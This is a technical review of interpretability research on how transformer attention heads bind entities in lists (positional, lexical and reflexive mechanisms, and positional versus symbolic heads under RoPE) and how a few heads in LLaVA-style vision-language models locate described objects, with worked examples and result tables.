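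Patching can also show what information each group of heads carries. Suppose a second text reads "Sue loves tea, Tom loves rum, Kim loves soup. Who loves soup?", and we copy the activity of some heads from this text into the model as it processes the running example. If the heads carry the answer, the model should output "Kim". If they carry a place in the list, it should output "Pete", who is third in the running example. Prakash and colleagues ran equivalent tests with texts about boxes, and also tested whether heads carry the label in the question. All 40 value fetchers carried the answer, while 5 of the 7 transmitters and 14 of the 20 detectors carried the place. The structure readers carried none of the three, and they are named only for where they attend.

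When Prakash and colleagues replaced the output of every head except these 72 with its average, accuracy stayed at the full model's 0.66. When they kept random sets of 72 heads instead, it fell to 0.00. The layers' other components stayed in place, so this doesn't mean that the 72 heads can do the task alone. Removing the position detectors from the full model lowered its accuracy to 0.04, removing the transmitters lowered it to 0.23, and removing the value fetchers lowered it to 0.19, but removing the structure readers lowered it only to 0.58.

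The circuit isn't complete, however. When the value fetchers were removed, the circuit scored zero, but the full model still scored 0.19. Other heads must do some of the same work, perhaps only when the value fetchers are missing.

The circuit also still works after fine-tuning. In three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B, the same heads alone recovered 88% to 97% of the full model's accuracy. Two of these versions, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, had been fine-tuned on arithmetic and were more accurate than Llama-7B on the box task (0.82 against 0.66). Most of the improvement seems to come from the value fetchers, because copying their outputs from the fine-tuned models into Llama-7B raised its accuracy to the same level.

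The weak part of this account is the claim that the transmitters carry position. Prakash and colleagues tried eleven variations of the position test, with extra text or changed wording in the second list, and patched only the transmitters. The model gave the answer predicted by position in 16% to 38% of cases, compared with 14% by chance. Adding a clause at the start of the list lowered the rate more than adding meaningless text there, and a clause like "the wheel is not in Box G" lowered it further. They suspect that the model counts pairs of objects and boxes, and also tracks how the two are related. Even so, the transmitters could well carry something other than position.

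### Three mechanisms that usually agree

That something is the subject of Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*. They argue that models combine three ways of getting from "jam" to "Joe":

- The positional mechanism uses a place in the list. Jam is in the second clause, so the model returns the name from the second clause.
- The lexical mechanism uses the word in the question. The model returns the name from the clause that contains "jam".
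- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer. When the model processes "jam" in the list, it copies a pointer from "Joe". The question's "jam" picks up this pointer and passes it to the last token, which uses it to find "Joe".

The causal mask gives a reason for the seemingly roundabout reflexive mechanism. For the question "What does Joe love?", the lexical mechanism would work well, because the vector for "jam" can contain the information that it belongs with Joe. It wouldn't work for "Who loves jam?", because the vector for "Joe" can't contain anything about jam, which comes later. The reflexive mechanism avoids this problem by using a pointer that starts at "Joe" and travels forward.

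All three mechanisms give "Joe", so ordinary questions can't distinguish them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built pairs of texts in which the mechanisms disagree. This takes a fourth person, so we add "Tim loves tea" to the running example. The second text is "Tim loves pie, Joe loves jam, Pete loves ale, Ann loves tea. Who loves pie?", and its answer is Tim. Just before the model retrieves the answer, we copy the whole vector at the last token from the run on the second text into the run on the first, which still asks about jam.

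| What controls the answer | Content of the copied vector | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional mechanism | first clause | Ann |
| Lexical mechanism | "pie" | Pete |
| Reflexive mechanism | pointer to "Tim" | Tim |
| Nothing in the copied vector | (no effect) | Joe |

The model could also output "Tim" if the vector already contained the answer itself rather than a pointer. To check this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used second texts whose answer doesn't occur in the first text. In our example, this would mean replacing Tim with Max in the second text. If the vector contained the answer, the model would still output "Max", but a pointer to Max would have no match in the first text. When they patched the usual layer, the model didn't give the missing name. When they patched one layer later, it did, so the model was able to name someone who wasn't in the text. This is good evidence that the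 vector first holds a pointer and only later the answer.

The experiments used nine instruction-tuned models with 2 to 72 billion parameters: three Gemma 2 models, four Qwen2.5 models and two Llama 3.1 models. The ten tasks ranged from boxes and musicians to chemistry experiments and Python dictionaries. All nine models did the boxes and music tasks, but only Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B did all ten tasks.

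### Why the middle of a list is different

Most of the tests used lists of 20 clauses. The positional mechanism determined the answer almost alone when the copied position was at the start or end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of answers when that position was in the middle. This U-shaped pattern held across models and tasks.

The positional signal is less precise for the middle clauses. If the copied position is clause 10, the model may return the name from clause 9 or 11, and is less likely to return one from further away. Simple classifiers could easily identify the first and last clauses from the model's vectors, but had trouble with the middle ones, whose vectors overlapped.

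The number of entities matters more than the length of the text. Earlier studies with two or three pairs found that position explains the answers well. Gur-Arieh and colleagues confirmed that position becomes unreliable in the middle of the list only as the list grows. When they padded shorter lists with filler sentences to match the length of a list of 20, the results hardly changed.

In the middle of a long list, the model relies instead on the lexical and reflexive mechanisms, and which one matters more depends on where the answer is in its clause. With three items per clause, the model relies mainly on the reflexive mechanism when the answer comes first, on the lexical one when it comes last, and on both when it is in between. The answer to "Who loves jam?" comes first in its clause, so the model should rely mostly on the reflexive mechanism there.

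Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarise all this in a small formula, which they call a causal model. After an intervention, let $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ be the clauses that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. The score of the candidate in clause $i$ is

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

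The first term is a bell curve centred on $i_P$, and its width $\sigma$ depends on the place in the list. Each of the other two terms adds a bonus to a single clause, since $\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\}$ is 1 for clause $i_L$ and 0 for all others. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

They ran 150 interventions for each of the 8,000 combinations of the three clauses and averaged the language model's probabilities for each combination. They fitted the weights on 70% of these averages and kept half of the rest for testing. The measure is Jensen–Shannon similarity, which is 1 when two distributions are identical and 0 when they don't overlap. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B on the music task, by the answer's place in its clause:

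| Version of the formula | First | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without the positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Positional term only, as a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Positional term only, as one exact clause | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
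| Equal probability for every clause | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues emphasise that the full formula averages 0.95, compared with 0.44 for the "prevailing view" that position alone decides. This comparison somewhat understates the role of position. The 0.44 is for a version that puts all its probability on one exact clause, and it does worse than giving every clause the same chance. A version that still uses only position but spreads its probability across clauses scores 0.69 to 0.84. The older account therefore needs two separate corrections, because position is less precise than researchers had assumed and it isn't the only mechanism.

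The 0.95 also measures only how well the formula matches averaged probabilities in texts where an intervention has made the mechanisms disagree, not the share of answers the formula gets right. In an ordinary text, the mechanisms all point to the same clause. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made just two of them agree, Gemma-2-2B consistently gave the entity that both pointed to. A diffuse positional signal in the middle of a list therefore need not produce a wrong answer, as long as the lexical or reflexive signal sharpens it.

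This may become unreliable in long texts. As Gur-Arieh and colleagues added more filler between the clauses of the boxes task, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional signal became more diffuse. With 10,000 tokens of filler, almost no positional information remained for the first half of the list, apart from the first clause. They suggest this could help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long inputs.

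### What is known about individual heads

None of the experiments in *Mixing Mechanisms* isolates an individual head. The vector at the last token is the sum of everything that earlier layers have added to it, including the outputs of all their heads. Copying the whole vector shows that it contains positional, lexical and reflexive information by a certain layer, but not which heads put that information there or use it afterwards. One head might carry all three signals, or each signal might have its own heads. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would need to score each head on how far it follows position or content.

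Gur-Arieh and colleagues also cut attention links, but for every head in a range of layers at once. Blocking the last token from attending to the queried item in the question, in layers 11 to 16 of Gemma-2-2B, lowered accuracy from 98% to 37%. When the answer came first in its clause, as in "Who loves jam?", they also blocked the question's "jam" from attending to the earlier "jam" and the token after it. Doing this in layers 8 to 12 lowered accuracy to 6%. The position transmitters and position detectors in Llama-7B use these same two links.

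Some of the "position" heads could also carry reflexive pointers. The reflexive mechanism is strongest when the answer comes first in its clause, as it does in the box task. The position test of Prakash and colleagues would have missed these pointers because its two texts had no objects or labels in common, so a copied pointer would have matched nothing. Gur-Arieh and colleagues showed that models fall back on position alone in such cases.

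Finding binding IDs in a model's vectors doesn't show that attention heads handle them. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on a binding task and found a signature of binding IDs even in multilayer perceptrons, which have no attention heads. Whether the IDs appeared depended on how diverse the training data was, not on the type of network.

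The best recent evidence on heads comes from Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*. In their texts, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The contents of R and S are then swapped, and the model has to say what Box R contains. In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 heads were enough for an accuracy of 0.89. The full model scored 1.00, and random sets of heads scored 0.34, about the same as guessing among three boxes. The model seems to keep the original pairs and work out the change when the question comes, rather than rewrite the whole list after the swap.

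Oh and Demberg then redirected a group of heads with much the same role as the position transmitters. They replaced only these heads' attention weights at the last token, using weights from a text where the answer was in the first clause. This raised the pre-softmax score of "rabbit", the first object in the original text, by 6.79. In a control where the other text had different objects in the same places, the score of the new object rose by only 0.26. So where these heads attend determines which place in the list the model retrieves from, and replacing their attention weights doesn't transfer the other text's object.

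They also changed the binding IDs in the queries and keys of the relevant heads, which shifted both attention and the answer. In the Gemma models, the IDs showed up clearly in both queries and keys, while in the Llama models they were mainly in the keys. Even heads with the same role may therefore work differently between model families.

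## Heads that follow position and heads that follow content

Swapping two items in a list can show whether a head follows position or content. In "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie. What does Joe love?", a head might attend from the last token mostly to the second clause. Swapping the last two clauses changes the list to "Ann loves ale, Pete loves pie, Joe loves jam". If the head still attends mostly to the second clause, which is now about Pete, it follows position. If its attention moves to the third clause along with Joe, it follows content. The right answer is "jam" both times, so the answer alone can't show which one the head follows.

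### Which name to avoid

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt to separate the two kinds of head in *Interpretability in the Wild*, a study of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. They gave the model sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". A model can solve this by finding the name that occurs twice and choosing the other one.

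Wang and colleagues traced the task to a circuit of 26 heads. At the second "John", a few heads detect that the name has occurred before. At the last token, four heads (L7 H3, L7 H9, L8 H6 and L8 H10) attend to the second "John" and collect this information. Later heads, the name movers, attend to a name and copy it to the output. The four heads change the name movers' queries so that the name movers attend to Mary rather than John. Wang and colleagues call the four S-Inhibition heads because they inhibit attention to the subject of the sentence.

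The S-Inhibition heads could be passing on "avoid the name John" (a token signal) or "avoid the name in second place" (a position signal). To separate the two, Wang and colleagues ran the model on altered sentences and copied the four heads' outputs into the run on the original sentence. One altered sentence, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", still repeats John but puts that name first, so the outputs carry the original token signal and an inverted position signal. Replacing both names throughout with unrelated ones keeps the position signal the same but makes the token signal useless.

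The table shows the average logit difference, which is the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". A difference of 3.55 makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John", and a negative difference makes "John" more likely.

| Token signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original ("avoid John") | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
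| Inverted ("avoid Mary") | 1.77 | −3.16 |

When the two signals conflict, position wins. With the right name and the wrong place, the model favours John, and with the wrong name and the right place, it still favours Mary. Wang and colleagues summarise the six results as

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

where each signal is 1 if original and −1 if inverted, and the token signal is 0 for an unrelated name. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, reuses both signals with the same weights.

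The meaning of "position" here is less clear. Adding text before the sentence left the logit difference unchanged, so the signal doesn't depend on how far into the text "John" appears. Wang and colleagues expect that it mostly encodes the distance between the two occurrences of "John", but they don't have a full account.

The S-Inhibition heads attend to the second "John" but pass along the position of the first "John". A swap test measures only where a head attends, so it can miss position information that the head passes along.

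### Two definitions that exclude each other

Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, turned the swap into a formal definition. Keep the query at the last token fixed, and let $s(x, j)$ be the score, before the softmax, that a head gives to the token vector $x$ at position $j$. Let $x_j$ be the vector that is actually at position $j$, and let $\pi$ be any reshuffling of the earlier positions. The head is positional on this input if

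$$s(x_{\pi(j)}, j) = s(x_j, j) \quad \text{for every } j \text{ and } \pi$$

and symbolic if

$$s(x_j, \pi(j)) = s(x_j, j) \quad \text{for every } j \text{ and } \pi$$

The first condition requires the score to stay the same when a different token is put at the same position. The second requires it to stay the same when a token is moved to a different position. "Symbolic" is their word for following content.

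A head can be both positional and symbolic only if it gives every earlier token the same score. Suppose a head gives Joe a score of 3 at position 2 and Pete a score of 1 at position 3. A positional head would also give Pete a 3 at position 2, but a symbolic head would give Pete a 1 there, as it does everywhere else. Pete can't get both scores, and a score of 2 would break each condition by 1.

Real heads rarely meet either condition exactly, so Urrutia and colleagues prove a version for heads that come close. The difference between Joe's score and Pete's is the sum of two changes: from Joe at position 2 to Pete at position 2, and from Pete at position 2 to Pete at position 3. The first change is zero for a positional head and the second is zero for a symbolic one. Squaring and averaging over all pairs gives

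$$\text{Var}(s) \le \overline{\Delta_{\text{pos}}^2} + \overline{\Delta_{\text{sym}}^2}$$

where the two terms on the right are the average squared violations of the two conditions. If both are small, the scores are nearly equal, and the softmax turns equal scores into uniform attention. So a head that picks out one thing must depend on position, on content or on some mixture of them.

### From weights to scores

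The definitions require testing every possible reshuffling, which is far too many, so Urrutia and colleagues swap two clauses at a time. They also use attention weights instead of raw scores. They average the weights on each clause's tokens, then use cosine similarity to compare the two averages before and after the swap. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

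Say the average weight is 0.08 on the second clause and 0.02 on the third, which gives the vector (0.08, 0.02). The positional score compares the vector after the swap with this one. The symbolic score compares it with (0.02, 0.08), the result if attention moves with the clauses. (These weights are invented.)

| Head's behaviour | Weights after the swap | Positional score | Symbolic score |
|---|---|---|---|
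| Attention stays in place | (0.08, 0.02) | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Attention moves with the clause | (0.02, 0.08) | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Attention evens out | (0.05, 0.05) | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The symbolic score of 0.47 comes from multiplying the entries pair by pair, adding the products (0.0016 + 0.0016 = 0.0032), and dividing by the product of the two vectors' lengths (0.0068). A head whose attention stays in place would have a symbolic score of zero only if one of the two clauses got no attention, so 0.47 doesn't mean that the head is 47% symbolic. Cosine similarity also ignores the lengths of the vectors, so a head whose weights fell from (0.08, 0.02) to (0.008, 0.002) would still get a positional score of 1.

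A head's overall scores are weighted averages over many swaps. A swap counts more when the two clauses have very different attention weights, because swapping two clauses that both get little attention reveals little. The averaging weights come from a softmax over these differences. For example, if one swap had a difference of 0.06 and another had 0.01, the first would count for 92% of the score at a softmax temperature of 0.02.

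### Why rotation speed matters

Under RoPE, every head has fast-rotating and slow-rotating pairs of entries. The table shows what happens to a query and a key of length 1 that point the same way before rotation.

| Rotation per token | Score 1 token apart | 10 tokens apart | 1,000 tokens apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 radian | 0.54 | −0.84 | 0.56 |
| 0.01 radians | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.84 |
| 0.0001 radians | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

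With the slowest pair, a good match still scores well across 1,000 tokens, which suits a head that has to find Joe wherever the name appears. The fastest pair suits a head that attends to a fixed distance, because moving one token nearly halves the score.

Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, found both uses in Gemma 7B. Most of the length of its queries and keys was in the slow pairs, but two heads in the first layer made unusual use of the fast pairs. One attended from each token to itself, and the other to the previous token. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) also reports that previous-token heads in a Llama model concentrate on high frequencies.

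Barbero and colleagues also show how to build a previous-token head. Every token has the same key, and the query is a copy of that key rotated back by one step. The query then lines up exactly with the key one token back and less well with the others. This is impossible without positional encoding, because identical tokens would get identical scores.

One fast pair can't distinguish all the positions in a long text. At 1 radian per token, 44 tokens are almost exactly seven full turns, so a token 44 places further back would get nearly the same score. A head can avoid this by combining pairs that turn at different speeds.

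Even the slow pairs can rotate too far in a long context. Over Llama 3's 128,000-token context, the slowest pair in standard RoPE would complete about two full turns, so a match could fail just because the two words are far apart. Llama 3 therefore uses slower rotations. Barbero and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter models in which the slowest quarter of the pairs didn't rotate. These models predicted text about as well as ordinary ones or slightly better, which suggests that the slow pairs aren't there to encode position.

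### Gemma's heads, one frequency at a time

Urrutia and colleagues tested this link in every head. A dot product is a sum over pairs of entries, so they took each pair's contribution separately, applied a softmax to it as if it were a head of its own, and ran the swap test on the result. Gemma-2-2B-it has 208 heads (26 layers of 8) with 128 pairs each, which makes 26,624 frequency tests.

The prompt listed 256 facts such as "Alice likes the color Red" and asked for one person's colour. Urrutia and colleagues chose nine evenly spaced clauses, asked about each in turn, and swapped them with one another. They plotted each head by its positional and symbolic scores on what they call the positional-symbolic plane.

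Heads in early layers tended to have high positional scores, and heads in late layers tended to be more symbolic. Across the model, the two scores were negatively correlated, as the exclusion result implies. The frequency profiles were also consistent, with slow pairs behaving symbolically and moderately fast pairs behaving positionally. Urrutia and colleagues saw the same link in smaller Llama 3.2 and Qwen2 models.

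L12 H0 follows both position and content. Most of the length of its key vectors is in the slow pairs, which gives it a fairly high symbolic score. A wide range of intermediate pairs also contributes, so its positional score is fairly high too. Analyzing only the head as a whole would miss this division between pairs.

The fastest pairs often scored high on both measures, which Urrutia and colleagues take as a sign of uniform attention. Averaging over clauses may contribute to these high scores. "Alice likes the color Red" is about six tokens long with its line break, and the fastest pair makes a full turn in about six tokens, so averaging over a clause would largely cancel its ups and downs. The previous-token heads in Gemma 7B rely on these same frequencies, so a test based on whole clauses would detect them poorly.

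The scores also depend on which fact the question is about. Symbolic behaviour was more common when the question concerned the first clause, but positional behaviour gradually overtook it as the tested clause moved towards the end of the list. "Positional head" is therefore shorthand for a head that behaves positionally on a particular input.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues found a different pattern in Gemma-2-2B, where position largely determined the answer at both the start and the end of a list. The results don't necessarily conflict, because their study measured which item the model retrieved, while the swap test covers all 208 heads, many of which may have no effect on the answer.

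### Tasks that need one kind of head

To determine whether a head needs the right frequencies or merely tends to use them, Urrutia and colleagues trained small models from scratch. Each had one layer, one head and one RoPE frequency, so the head couldn't switch to another frequency if the given one was unsuitable.

The first task, called Index, gives a list of symbols and then a number, and the model has to return the symbol at that position. A symbolic head can't do this, because shuffling the list would leave its output unchanged while the right answer changes. In the second task, called Retrieval, the input is a list such as "Joe 3, Ann 7, Pete 1, Joe", and the model has to return Joe's number. Here a positional head fails. If Joe's entry and Ann's trade places, the answer stays the same but the head's attention stays with the old place. (This second proof assumes a very simple model,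 since enough extra computation after the head could work around the problem.)

The researchers trained models with ten rotation speeds, from no rotation to one full turn over the 33 tokens of the input. The models did well on Index only with the faster rotations and on Retrieval only with the slower ones. This is causal evidence because the researchers set the speed themselves, but it comes from models with a single head.

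When the rotations were too slow for Index, accuracy was lowest in the middle of the list and higher at both ends. The head solves Index by giving each position its own angle. At a speed of π/33 radians per token, a position ten places from the correct one scores 0.58, compared with 1 for the correct one. At a tenth of that speed it scores 0.995, which makes the two hard to distinguish. A position in the middle has neighbors with similar scores on both sides, while one at the end has them on only one side. A similar effect might explain why the positional signal that Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied is blurred in the middle of long lists, although they worked with much larger models.

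A third task requires both kinds of information. Given "Joe 3, Ann 7, Joe 5, Joe", the model has to return the number from Joe's most recent entry, which is 5. Urrutia and colleagues prove that neither a purely positional nor a purely symbolic head can do this in a simple one-layer model. Two frequencies are enough, because one pair doesn't rotate and gives both of Joe's entries the same high score, while the other rotates slowly and adds a little more for the nearer entry. In training, models with one frequency failed, and models with two solved the task as long as the second rotation wasn't too fast.

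In a follow-up, *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) trained 12-layer models with one head per layer to follow chains of steps. Each step was a number of places to jump back in one version of the task and a letter to match in the other. Accuracy peaked once the heads had become clearly positional or symbolic. The number version needed both kinds of head, while the letter version needed only symbolic ones. The models could solve the letter version on much longer inputs, which fits the idea that finding something by its content depends less on the length of the text.

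### Position inside the content, and heads the model may not need

The definitions count everything in a token's vector as content, but a vector can also encode position, for example as an ordering ID. The value fetchers in Llama-7B would probably count as symbolic, although they seem to find the right name partly by its place in the list.

GPT-2 small is an even clearer case because it adds a position vector to each token's vector at the start instead of using RoPE. Its attention scores therefore depend only on the vectors. Taken literally, the definition makes all its heads symbolic, even though the name movers depend more on the position signal than on the token signal. A high symbolic score makes it unlikely that a head's own rotations tie it to one place, but the model may still use position.

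The scores also don't measure whether the model needs a head for its answer, and Urrutia and colleagues didn't mask or redirect any head in Gemma. Even masking might not be conclusive. When Wang and colleagues removed all three main name movers from GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over their function.

Shi, Yin and Li (2026), in *Two Principles for Autoregressive Language Modeling*, intervened on frequencies in larger models. They removed one pair's contribution from the full head, rather than treating each pair as a separate head, and measured how much the attention weights changed. They also stopped one pair from rotating while keeping its content, which isolates the effect of position. In Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models, heads that retrieve information relied mainly on frequencies below a certain band, while more positional heads relied on the band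 and the frequencies above it, though many heads did both.

In a 380-million-parameter model trained on texts of 2,048 tokens, the pairs in this band took about 2,650 and 3,530 tokens to complete a turn. Both turns are longer than the texts, so every position gets its own angle, as in the Index task.

Shi and colleagues then stopped rotating these two of the 32 pairs in all of this model's heads. Its average score on tasks that require finding information in a text fell from 27.7% to 21.6%, while its score on commonsense questions hardly changed. So retrieval in this model depended on these rotations, but the intervention affected every head at once, so it doesn't show which heads mattered.

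## Three heads that locate the described object in LLaVA and similar models

Developers have trained some vision-language models to output the region of a picture that matches a description, either as box coordinates or through an extra module that draws outlines. LLaVA-1.5, an open model that Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, is mainly built to answer in text. Kang and colleagues found that a few of its attention heads, which they call localization heads, still show where the described object is, although the average over all heads is too noisy to be much use. The 7-billion-parameter version has 1,024 heads, and the attention maps of three of them are enough to draw a box around the object about as accurately as models trained for the task.

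### Finding the heads

Kang and colleagues search for localization heads using each head's attention from the last token of the description to the image tokens. LLaVA-1.5 has 576 image tokens in a 24 × 24 grid. A localization head should attend to the image rather than the text, and to one place in the image rather than many. Kang and colleagues test for these two properties in turn, and skip the first two layers because earlier research suggests that those layers work differently from the rest.

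The first test uses the attention sum, which is the total weight that a head gives to the image:

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{P^2} a_i$$

Here $P^2$ is the number of image tokens. Kang and colleagues averaged $S$ for each head over 1,000 random pairs from the training set of RefCOCO, a dataset of photographs with short descriptions of particular objects. They sorted the heads by this average and set the threshold where the curve bends most sharply, at 0.24 for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

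Most heads fall below the threshold, even though it is low. If the input had 100 text tokens alongside the 576 image tokens, a head that spread its attention evenly would put 0.85 of it on the image. So most heads put far less attention on the image than an even spread would.

The second test uses spatial entropy, which measures how far a head's attention is split into separate clusters. The first step is to mark every patch whose weight is above the map's mean. The next is to group marked patches that touch, including at a corner. If there are $N$ groups and group $n$ contains $|C_n|$ patches, the entropy is

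$$H = -\sum_{n=1}^{N} p_n \log p_n, \qquad p_n = \frac{|C_n|}{\sum_{m=1}^{N} |C_m|}$$

Take two invented attention maps on a 4 × 4 grid:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.01 & 0.01 & 0.01 & 0.01 \\ 0.01 & 0.08 & 0.07 & 0.01 \\ 0.01 & 0.07 & 0.08 & 0.01 \\ 0.01 & 0.01 & 0.01 & 0.01 \end{pmatrix} \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.08 & 0.01 & 0.01 & 0.07 \\ 0.01 & 0.01 & 0.01 & 0.01 \\ 0.01 & 0.01 & 0.01 & 0.01 \\ 0.07 & 0.01 & 0.01 & 0.08 \end{pmatrix}$$

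Both maps have an attention sum of 0.42, so the first test can't tell them apart. Both also have a mean of about 0.026, which leaves the same four large weights above it. In map A the four patches touch and form one group. That group's share is 1, and since log 1 is 0, the entropy is 0. In map B each of the four patches is a group of its own with a share of ¼, so the entropy is −4 × ¼ × log ¼, or about 1.39 with natural logarithms. A map with one group of six patches and two stray patches would be in between, at 0.74. (Kang and colleagues state that the measure runs from 0 to 1, but the formula they print has no such upper limit.)

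The entropy depends only on the sizes of the groups, so a single spot of attention gets a perfect score of 0 whether it is on the blue mug, the green mug or an empty corner. An attention sink also scores 0 if one patch takes so much of the weight that no other patch is above the mean. A head that always attends to the same strip of the image would get a good score too. According to Gandikota and Bau, the code that Kang and colleagues released drops heads whose attention is concentrated on the bottom row, a filter specific to LLaVA.

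A low entropy on one image is therefore weak evidence, so Kang and colleagues look for heads that have low entropy across many images. For each of 1,000 RefCOCO pairs, they note the ten heads with the lowest entropy among those that pass the first test. A head's selection frequency is the percentage of pairs for which it is among those ten. They run the count five times and average the results.

Only a few heads have a high selection frequency. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, L14 H24 comes first and L14 H13 second. In the 13-billion-parameter version, the three selected heads are L15 H39, L16 H30 and L7 H2. The top three stayed the same when Kang and colleagues tried other thresholds for the attention sum, and when they counted the single lowest head or the lowest 14 instead of the lowest ten.

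This procedure does not use the object's true location, so comparing its results with that location is an independent test. For every head with a selection frequency of at least 1%, Kang and colleagues measured the IoU between its above-average patches and the object's true outline, averaged over 1,000 pairs. The Spearman correlation between selection frequency and IoU, which is 1 when the two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was above 0.7 in every model. Heads that often form a single compact cluster therefore also tend to form it on the described object.

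Overlap between a head's attention and the described object doesn't prove that the attention depends on the description. A head that always attended to the most prominent object in an image would often overlap with the described object too. But RefCOCO has about seven descriptions per image, spread over different objects, so such a head would often be wrong. Accuracy at locating the described object is therefore a better test.

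### From three maps to a box or a mask

To locate an object, Kang and colleagues take the attention maps of the three top-ranked heads and blur each one slightly to remove noise. They then add the maps together patch by patch, which favours patches that several heads attend to, and keep the patches whose sum is above the mean across patches. For example, if the three heads give one patch weights of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.04, its sum is 0.09. Another patch that gets 0.03 from one head and nothing from the other two has a sum of 0.03. If the mean is 0.04, only the first patch is kept.

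If the remaining patches form several separate regions, the method keeps the largest and draws the tightest box around it. Without the blurring, accuracy in LLaVA-1.5-13B falls only slightly, from 87.2% to 85.5%.

Patch size limits the precision of a box made from patches. LLaVA-1.5 resizes each image to 336 pixels square and divides it into patches 14 pixels wide. If an object fills 5 × 5 patches and the box is one patch too large on every side, the IoU is 25/49, or 0.51, just above the usual threshold of 0.5. For an object of 3 × 3 patches, the same error gives an IoU of 9/25, or 0.36, which is below the threshold.

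A mask marks the object's exact pixels, which requires more detail than this grid can provide. Kang and colleagues get the mask from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a separate model that outlines whatever is in a given box. The heads only provide the box, so the mask scores measure the heads and SAM together.

### Results in ten models

The table shows the percentage of cases in which the predicted box had an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box, on the validation splits of three datasets. Descriptions average 3.6 words in RefCOCO and RefCOCO+ and 8.4 in RefCOCOg. GroundVLP is the best of the earlier methods that need no training for the task. Shikra-7B and CogVLM-17B are vision-language models trained to locate objects.

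| Method | RefCOCO | RefCOCO+ | RefCOCOg |
|---|---|---|---|
| GroundVLP | 65.0 | 68.8 | 74.7 |
| Three heads of DeepSeek-VL-1.3B | 73.2 | 62.0 | 65.2 |
| Three heads of Mini-Gemini-2B | 74.0 | 62.5 | 65.1 |
| Three heads of InternVL-6B | 85.2 | 78.0 | 81.1 |
| Three heads of Yi-VL-6B | 85.1 | 78.9 | 80.5 |
| Three heads of DeepSeek-VL-7B | 85.3 | 77.8 | 81.1 |
| Three heads of ShareGPT4V-7B | 86.1 | 79.7 | 82.4 |
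| Three heads of LLaVA-7B | 80.3 | 74.5 | 77.5 |
| Three heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B | 86.5 | 80.1 | 82.3 |
| Three heads of LLaVA-13B | 82.8 | 79.3 | 79.8 |
| Three heads of LLaVA-1.5-13B | 87.2 | 82.7 | 84.3 |
| Shikra-7B | 87.0 | 81.6 | 82.3 |
| CogVLM-17B | 92.8 | 88.7 | 89.8 |

On RefCOCO, three heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B come within half a point of Shikra-7B, which uses the same underlying language model, and beat GroundVLP by 21.5 points. CogVLM-17B is still clearly better. Kang and colleagues' claim that their method beats earlier training-free ones by a large margin holds only for the models with at least 6 billion parameters. The two smallest models do worse than GroundVLP on RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg.

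Many earlier training-free methods rely on CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption. These methods have trouble with words like "left", so their designers split the description into parts or add a separate step to handle positions. The localization heads work without either, because the language model has already processed the whole description when its last token attends to the image.

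The mask results are similar. Kang and colleagues score them by dividing the total overlap across all images by the total area covered. On RefCOCO, LLaVA-1.5-7B gets 74.2, compared with 74.1 for LISA-7B, a fine-tuned model that also uses part of SAM to draw its masks. On the ReasonSeg test set, where a query might be "the container used for drinking, located next to the plate" instead of "the blue mug", LLaVA gets 48.7 and LISA 48.8.

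Three heads may be too few for small models. F-LMM, an earlier method, trains extra modules to draw masks from the attention of all the heads. With LLaVA-1.5-7B it scores 75.2 on RefCOCO, only one point more than the three heads. With DeepSeek-VL-1.3B it scores 75.0, while three heads score 56.3. Information about the object's location might be spread over more heads in the smaller model, though the trained modules could also be correcting inaccurate attention maps.

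The models do much worse when they have to write the coordinates themselves. Kang and colleagues report that LLaVA-1.5-7B finds 2.92% of the objects in RefCOCOg this way, compared with 82.3% for its three heads. The real gap is probably smaller. In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models*, the same model scored 35% at writing box coordinates, averaged over three overlap thresholds, two of them stricter than 0.5. Those images were easier because each had only one object of the requested kind, but the result shows that LLaVA can write usable boxes in some conditions.

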